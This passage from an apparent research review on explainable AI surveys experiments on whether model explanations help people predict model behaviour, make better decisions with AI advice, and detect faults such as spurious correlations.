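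Other results from 2026 conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's own explanations helped a predictor anticipate its behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two models with five predictors and found no gain from the models' explanations. When its researchers trained the two models to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often false. The paper suggests that its results may differ from the positive ones because the kinds of task differ.

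Researchers also use this method to test descriptions of what happens inside a network. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that break a network's internal activity into "concepts" and label each one with a list of words. Adding the explanations changed the predictor's answers only slightly, and the researchers suspect that the predictor was mostly solving the original task itself. As in the forward tests by Hase and Bansal, the network was wrong on half of the cases, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 70%, so it seems to have made many of the same mistakes as the network it was predicting.

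Explanations of very different quality could also lead to the same score. For a network that sorted short biographies by profession, one method's main concept for "dentist" was a list including "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another method's main concept was a list including "Professor" and "Scholarship", which counted against "dentist". Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on the test that distinguished dentists from physicians and surgeons.

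One remedy is to replace the names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to learn what each one means. When Poché and colleagues tried this, a deliberately empty explanation that only revealed the real name behind each label beat every genuine method. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test, as well as more cases where the network is wrong.

Better controls can deal with some of these problems, but a language model is still a poor guide to how much effort an explanation takes a person. Participants in a study by Narayanan and colleagues were slower when rules used newly defined concepts than when the rules spelled out every condition. The paper compared defining such a concept to naming a node in a neural network, so someone reading descriptions of hundreds of units inside a network might have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.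 A language model's prediction score would not measure that difficulty, or whether a person was so absorbed in the explanation that she missed an unusual detail such as the third bathroom.

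## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

In experiments published between 2018 and 2022, people who got a model's advice with an explanation usually made better decisions than people who got no help, but they seldom did clearly better than people who got the same advice without an explanation.

### Compared with what?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the American law-school admission test. They chose items on which the model was about as accurate as an average person. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.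 For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME scored as most influential.

The results for beer reviews were as follows.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and its confidence | 89% |
| People with the recommendation, its confidence and an explanation | 88% |

Accuracy in the last group, which received explained advice, was 6 percentage points higher than among people working alone. It was 1 point lower than in the third group, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Only the comparison with the third group separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

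None of the other kinds of explanation significantly beat the confidence score on any task. Some participants saw explanations for the model's two most likely answers, while others saw both only when the model was unsure. One of the researchers also wrote or selected explanations by hand, to see how much very good ones could help. Explanations tended to make people accept the model's advice whether or not it was right, so the gains from following correct advice were offset by the losses from following wrong advice.

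People helped by the model did better than either people or the model alone on all three tasks, with or without explanations. The gain over people working alone was about 20% for the law-school questions but only 2% for the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the size of the gain depended on whether people and the model made different mistakes. The model was right about many of the beer reviews and law-school questions that people found hard, but there were few such cases among the book reviews.

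They designed the study this way because earlier papers had mostly compared people who got explained advice with people who got no help. They list eight results from those papers, and in every one the model would have done better without the person. In the apartment-price study, for example, people were off by an average of $331,000 working alone and $232,000 with the model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

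The comparison that matters depends on the choice someone faces. A court that must leave the decision to a judge needs to know whether the judge does better with help. A company that already shows its staff a model's advice needs to know whether adding an explanation would lead to better decisions than the advice alone. The model's own accuracy matters most to someone who could use the model without a human decision-maker.

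### When the model is far better than the person

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had made up the rest. People are very bad at this task, but a simple linear model was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews.

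| Help | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap of the most heavily weighted words | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Here the explanations seem to pass both tests. People who saw the heatmap with the model's answer did 21 points better than people with no help and 11 points better than people who saw only the answer. But people shown one sentence about the model's accuracy did at least as well. Heatmaps without the model's answer raised accuracy only slightly.

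Most of the heatmap's benefit could have come from people following the model more often, without getting better at telling when it was right. People with the heatmap followed 78.7% of its answers. Suppose they had picked which ones to follow at random. They would have been right whenever they followed a correct answer or rejected a wrong one:

(0.787 × 87%) + (0.213 × 13%) = 71.2%

Their actual score was 72.5%, barely higher. Highlighting random words also led people to follow the model more often, though not as often as the real heatmap did (73.4%). People falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate still did better than people told nothing about its accuracy.

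Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) made a similar objection in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. When a model is this much better than people, anything that makes its superiority clear will improve their decisions. The hotel study is therefore good evidence that explanations can persuade people to take good advice, but weak evidence that they help people judge whether advice is good.

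### When person and model are closer in skill

Zhang and colleagues wanted a task on which people could reasonably overrule the model. Their participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To make up for their inexperience, they had 20 practice rounds and a column of statistics showing how often people with each attribute earned more than that amount. They made their own prediction first, then saw the model's and chose between the two. Their own predictions were right about 65% of the time, and the model's 75%.

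In the first experiment, with 72 people, confidence scores had the intended effect on trust. When people could see the score, they switched to the model's answer more often if the model was more than 80% confident. They did not do so when the score was hidden. Yet seeing the score did not make their final decisions more accurate. The cases the model was unsure about were also hard for people, so those who rejected its doubtful answers had no better answers of their own.

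The second experiment replaced the confidence scores with SHAP explanations, drawn as colored bars. The researchers had hoped that people would be more careful when the explanation showed no strong reasons on either side. People switched about equally often however confident the model was, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the explanations, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

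Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a much larger test, with 1,058 people guessing ages from photographs of faces. Everyone who got advice got it from the same model, but the accompanying saliency maps differed. Some were real maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Others came from a second model trained to rely partly on the background, and a third set highlighted random spots near the edge of the picture.

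| Help | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a map from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |

The model alone was off by 8.5 years. Its guesses clearly helped people, but the differences between the last four rows were not statistically significant. Their order is what we would expect if good maps helped a little. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a benefit of a few months is still possible.

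Two much simpler changes matched the real maps in accuracy. One group saw the model as a character called Pat, who "isn't perfect", and another saw a range of likely ages instead of a single guess. Both groups had an average error of 8.0 years. Participants also had trouble recognizing a bad explanation. They rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the random ones 4.7. One person noticed that the AI had done a poor job of finding the face but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right.

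Whether explanations help may also depend on how much people already know about a task. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested four common kinds of explanation on two tasks. One was predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, which most people have some intuitions about. The other was predicting the main type of forest cover in an area, which few people know anything about. They tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and match their trust to its reliability. The effects differed considerably between the two tasks, and many of the explanations brought none of these benefits on the forest task. This may be because people need some knowledge of their own to notice that a model's reason is a bad one. Two tasks are too few to establish this, however, and the three benefits are not the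 same as better decisions.

### What do the pooled results say?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers first convert each result to a standard unit, usually Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For the beer reviews, advice with an explanation had an effect of about +0.8 compared with no help, and about −0.2 compared with advice without one.

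Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analyzed the two comparisons separately in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They narrowed 393 records to nine articles, all reporting accuracy on classification tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied AI assistance more broadly, with or without explanations, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same three researchers later covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), drawing on 420 papers.

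| Synthesis | Comparison | Results pooled | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice against no help | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained advice against advice alone | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
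| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In the first two rows, as with the beer reviews, explained advice had a medium-sized benefit over no help, based on 5,083 people, but almost none over plain advice. The second estimate is based on only 999 observations, and its interval includes both a small benefit and a slight harm. Individual experiments varied even more, and Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74.

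They also counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so they classified Bansal and colleagues' baseline group as having already received "explained" advice. That experiment therefore contributed to the first row but not to the second, although it is one of the best tests of what an explanation adds.

In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. With explanations, the effect size for people working with AI was 0.62 compared with people alone and −0.25 compared with the better of people alone or AI alone. Without them, the figures were 0.65 and −0.21. This test is less direct than the one by Schemmer and colleagues because it mostly compares experiments with different tasks and participants. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues thought the result clear enough to suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations.

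Whether people or the AI did better alone was a much better guide to the outcome. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect size of 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of -0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task are probably also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

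The largest synthesis devoted to explanations, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), tripled the number of articles to 27, with 4,589 people in the comparison with no help and 7,706 in the comparison with advice alone. It again found that people performed better with explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with advice alone. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples) made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

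The results in *AutoAnalysis* are more favorable to explanations. Among experiments with generative AI, those in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But this result is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

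### Where explanations did help

Some experiments, including the study of meals by Buçinca and colleagues, found that explanations helped more than the advice alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed data from Bansal and colleagues and from an experiment on spotting deceptive text. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people could already do. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

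In several of these cases, the model was much more accurate than people working alone. This was true of the hotel reviews and of the meals, where people were right 46% of the time and the AI 75%. Explanations brought people closer to the AI's accuracy but not past it. That gain matters when a person has to stay in charge, but simply stating the model's accuracy might have helped about as much.

The heatmap study by Nguyen and colleagues is harder to explain this way. On everyday photographs, people who saw heatmaps did better than both the classifier alone and people who saw only its confidence score. Nearly everyone can recognize the objects in such photographs, so participants could check the label against the picture. Heatmaps were not as successful with dog breeds, which most people cannot tell apart. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues more generally that explanations rarely lead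 to complementary performance because they rarely let people verify the AI's answer.

Whether explanations help may also depend on whether people get feedback they can learn from. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, people using AI did somewhat better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.30), though the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

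Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when an explanation signals a reliable answer. The idea is plausible, but only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. In two of the experiments described above, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether they had been right, as did Zhang and colleagues, but explanations still did not improve decisions in either study. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the better results with feedback may come from other differences between the studies.

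## Why did explanations often make people follow wrong advice?

The most likely reason is that an explanation makes advice look well founded but rarely gives people a quick way to check it. Checking can take as much work as making the decision without help, so many people skip it. Researchers have proposed several versions of this account, some better supported than others.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

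In a psychology experiment, Langer and others asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go first with a small job. People agreed 60% of the time when given no reason, and 94% when told the person was in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calories, nutrients and how certain the app was, and ten saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

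Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people did in each of the other groups. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebo group and all ten in the group with real explanations. With groups this small, a gap between zero and four would come up by chance nearly one time in ten. The placebo also contained some information, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and all four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result.

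*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), a much larger study, also used a placebo. It asked 796 crowdworkers which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately, using bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw random bars scored 54.8%, perhaps because some picked the model with the smaller displayed error. Charts of the weights in two simple linear models did no better than random bars (54.2% and 50.9%). People learned little from the real explanations, but the study can't show that empty ones persuade anyone, because participants received no advice and every group saw a chart.

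The experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people could improve just by following the model more often, provides better evidence of persuasion. According to the reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by 7 percentage points compared with showing only the model's answer, while real highlighting raised it by 10.

People do not accept every explanation, though. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), a study of predictions about Eurovision songs, found that bogus explanations made people less likely to follow the AI. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), even full explanations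 of a trustworthy system lowered trust compared with none, perhaps because they were too long or complex. So people can take an explanation as a sign of competence, but they also notice at least some of what it contains.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, started from the idea that people skip explanations to save effort. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis.

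The study's 199 crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, under cognitive forcing, had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

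| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, and people seem to have resisted good advice as well as bad. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67% with cognitive forcing.

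Cognitive forcing may also have helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by Need for Cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient and the right replacement from 2% to 11% in the high group. The share rose from 3% to 6% in the low group, which was not a significant change. But the two groups gained similar amounts on finding the ingredient alone (21 and 17 points). The researchers also analyzed the groups separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing them directly.

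Users rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex. People high in Need for Cognition, who seemed to benefit most, also trusted and liked these designs less than immediate explanations. Of all the designs, those that people liked and trusted least tended to be the ones they did best with when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore probably choose one that encourages over-reliance.

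The experiment shows that the timing of advice matters, but it is less clear whether people read the explanations more carefully. Someone who has already chosen an answer may stick to it without reading anything, and someone who has to ask for advice may not bother. Every version of the AI came with an explanation, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the delay.

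### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, accept that people avoid effort but think they do so strategically, by weighing the work of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. On this view, an explanation makes no difference if checking it takes as long as doing the task. It should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

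The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, explanations made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, they reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 × 25 mazes too.

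In later studies, they changed the cost of checking and the reward for being right:

- When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right…"), people over-relied more than with a highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer.
- When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people followed wrong answers less often.

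The result for written directions doesn't fit the competence account well. If simply having an explanation impressed people, the directions should have made them more trusting than no explanation did, but they didn't.

These studies are the best evidence on the causes of over-reliance because the researchers changed one source of effort or reward at a time. But the explanations were unusually helpful because every mistake left a visible break in the path, and LIME and SHAP do not mark a model's mistakes this way.

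### Can people check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations seldom help because they seldom let people check the AI's answer. They contrast two tasks. If someone asks where Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, which is enough to confirm the answer. But if the AI calls a movie review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A person can find this out only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

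Some predictions are impossible to check at the time. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a list of the factors behind the prediction can seem reasonable even when the prediction is wrong. An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, which can lead someone to reject the answer by mistake.

When people can easily check an AI's answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10% correctly. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so together they identify 10% + (80% × 90%) = 82% of the images correctly.

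Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, the person and AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. This is limited evidence, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results had been published, and all five successes came from mazes or question answering.

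Language models can cite sources for people to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a question-answering study by Kim and others in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, although the explanations left out how the sources supported the answers.

### How much could an ideal user gain?

Explanations may also fail because they contain nothing useful for the decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose calculating, before running a study, how much decisions could improve. The researcher specifies the possible decisions, the possible facts and a score for each combination. She then calculates the average score of an ideal user, who knows how likely each fact is given the details of a case and always makes the best choice.

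An explanation is worth nothing to this ideal user. A method such as SHAP computes its output from the case and the model, so it cannot contain any information about the right decision that was not already in the case. Real people miss things, and an explanation can help them use details they would have overlooked. The ideal user's score is therefore a ceiling on what they can achieve with the same information. Two quantities follow:

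value of the case details = ideal score with the details − ideal score without them

room for improvement = ideal score with the details − ideal score from people's own decisions alone

Suppose 100 people apply for loans and 60 of them would repay. A lender who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 60 times. The applications show that 50 people have a steady income and 50 do not. In the first group 45 would repay, and in the second 15 would. An ideal lender who used the applications would approve the first group, refuse the second and be right 45 + 35 = 80 times, 20 more than without them.

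If loan officers make 77 correct decisions without explanations, and no other way of using those decisions beats following them, explanations can raise the score to at most 80. A study would need a very large sample to detect a gain of 3 points or less. If the officers make 65 correct decisions, explanations could add up to 15 points. A measured improvement of 2 points would be two thirds of the possible gain in the first case and less than a seventh in the second.

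The ceiling is too low if people know something that isn't in the file, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview. Guo and colleagues test for this by checking whether people's decisions improve the ideal score. The calculation also requires past cases with known outcomes and an agreed way to score mistakes. In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends making both calculations first and testing people only if there is enough to gain.

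For the beer and book reviews, Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so the calculation would have predicted the disappointing result. But the calculation does not explain why people accepted more wrong advice, since useless information could simply have had no effect. One of the other accounts is still needed to explain that.

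Guo and colleagues also dispute the claim about checking. A statement of a model's overall accuracy can help people decide when to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't verify any single answer. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Fok and Weld asked when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, whereas Guo and colleagues count any improvement in the person's decisions.

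### Were the experiments at fault?

Defenders of explanations can object that crowdworkers have little reason to care about an invented task. The maze study partly supports this objection, since people followed fewer wrong answers for 50 cents than for one cent. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller, who had earlier reviewed the psychology of explanation, notes that the experiments showing a lack of engagement used members of the public and low stakes. He also cites a review by Schulze and Hertwig that found many biases are less common when people can practice and get feedback.

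However, explanations did not clearly help the fraud analysts described earlier either, though they were experts judging real transactions. Experts may also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who made their own judgment first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though it was more accurate. In the experiments on reviews and law-school questions, explanations written or selected by a researcher did no better, so weak explanation methods are not the whole problem.

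A better objection concerns how researchers count over-reliance. Fok and Weld point out that someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. In the carbohydrate experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient on 42% of the meals and the AI on 75%, so anyone who couldn't spot the AI's mistakes would have done best to follow it every time. But those mistakes were visible, because the AI had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph, and people without AI found it about half the time.

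### Evidence in place of recommendations

Miller proposes that in some situations the AI should stop recommending answers. He compares two friends. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Miller thinks cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's recommendation.

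He calls the alternative evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor is examining a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The tool narrows these to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore and makes the diagnosis. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favor, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color as evidence against.

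Miller intends this approach for important decisions that people have time to consider. He admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce their mental effort.

Le and colleagues tested the idea by asking people whether a house's price was low, medium or high. For each price range, the tool showed how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against it, using the formula:

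weight of evidence = log(probability of the feature in that price range ÷ its probability in the others)

A feature three times as common among expensive houses as among other houses is evidence for a high price. People who saw the evidence for all three price ranges made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation with the evidence for it. They were also less likely to over-rely on the AI, though slightly more likely to reject good advice.

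*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a later study, found no gain in accuracy. In it, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. The recommendation made people say "yes" on weaker evidence, while the evidence-only group stayed close to people without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendation still made them more willing to say "yes".

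Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias, which could matter a great deal if "yes" means accusing a suspect. The lower threshold is harder to call a fault in the word task, because people without AI were already strongly inclined to say "no".

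## Do explanations help people find a model's faults?

Explanations have helped people find a model's faults in some experiments, mostly when the fault was easy to see and people knew roughly what to look for. When people did not know what the fault might be, explanations made them a little more cautious but rarely led them to reject the model.

Developers and auditors have good reason to want help finding a model's faults, because a model can learn a shortcut, such as recognizing wolves by the snow around them, and still score well on tests. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test data often contain the same misleading cue as the training data. High accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model will perform where the cue is missing.

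### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (CHI 2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which people can read because it adds up one curve per feature. The other five used SHAP to explain a model made of decision trees. The researchers built into the task problems that six other data scientists had said they often met at work.

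| Problem | In the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of high earners had their age replaced by the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate data | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
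| Too few cases | How would you improve the model, given 20 of its errors? | 8 of 11 |

Although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, participants found the four faults in the data (the first four rows) only 11 times out of a possible 44. They did much better on the last two problems, but people can doubt data from 1994 without seeing a chart. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

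The charts showed the fault in the ages as a spike in the predictions at 38. One participant noticed the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features seemed to matter most. The rearranged charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready to deploy than not. At most 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant.

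People with more experience gave lower ratings for deployment, as did those who read the charts more accurately. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, which supports Rudin's preference for readable models, although the two groups were looking at different models. The study shows that data scientists misread explanations, but neither part had a group without tools, and participants might have found even fewer faults without explanations.

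Crowdworkers can also be too trusting. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied the amount of "trust junk" in explanations of a biased model and found, as its title states, that the junk led to unjustified support for the model.

### Would you sell this classifier?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs with the model's labels and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of map.

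| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned to rely on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They also rejected a model with some of its weights reset to random values and a model tested on breeds that were not in its training data. In all three cases, they relied mainly on the predicted labels, which they could see were wrong, and seldom mentioned the maps.

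Testers were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said the saliency maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model. In a separate check without testers, the researchers trained a network on pictures with every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When pictures contained no animal, the network distinguished sky from bamboo 97% of the time, and the maps highlighted the background. The maps could therefore show that a model relied on backgrounds, but testers did not always act on this.

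Every tester saw maps, so the study cannot show how much the maps helped. The low ratings for the background model suggest that they helped somewhat. Adebayo and colleagues also caution that most people know what dogs look like. On an unfamiliar task, testers could not have relied on the labels so easily.

### Known and unknown faults

Suppose an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. In the training data, most X-rays of arthritic knees came from one hospital and have its tag in a corner. The model has learned to predict arthritis from the tag.

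If the engineer suspects this, she can add the tag to an X-ray of a healthy knee and see whether the model's answer changes. She can also check whether a saliency map of the tagged X-ray highlights the corner. But if she has never thought about tags, she will probably look at explanations for whatever X-rays she has. No map can highlight a tag unless one of those X-rays has one, and even then she has to notice the highlighted corner and realize that it matters.

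In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted spurious cues, which are features that go along with the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

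Before testing any explanation, they checked that the network had learned the cue. They took pictures without the cue that the network had put in some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched:

spurious score = pictures that switch to the cue's class ÷ pictures tested

If adding a tag switches the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any cue, and called it sound if it scored below 0.10 for every cue. Anyone who already suspects the tag can run this check without an explanation, so explanations would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects.

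The researchers then measured how similar different saliency maps looked, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows the results for the tagged hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

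The first row shows that the maps can reveal a visible cue if the tester knows to include it. But the second row shows that the maps also gave false alarms, marking the tag when the network was not using it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew about the cue.

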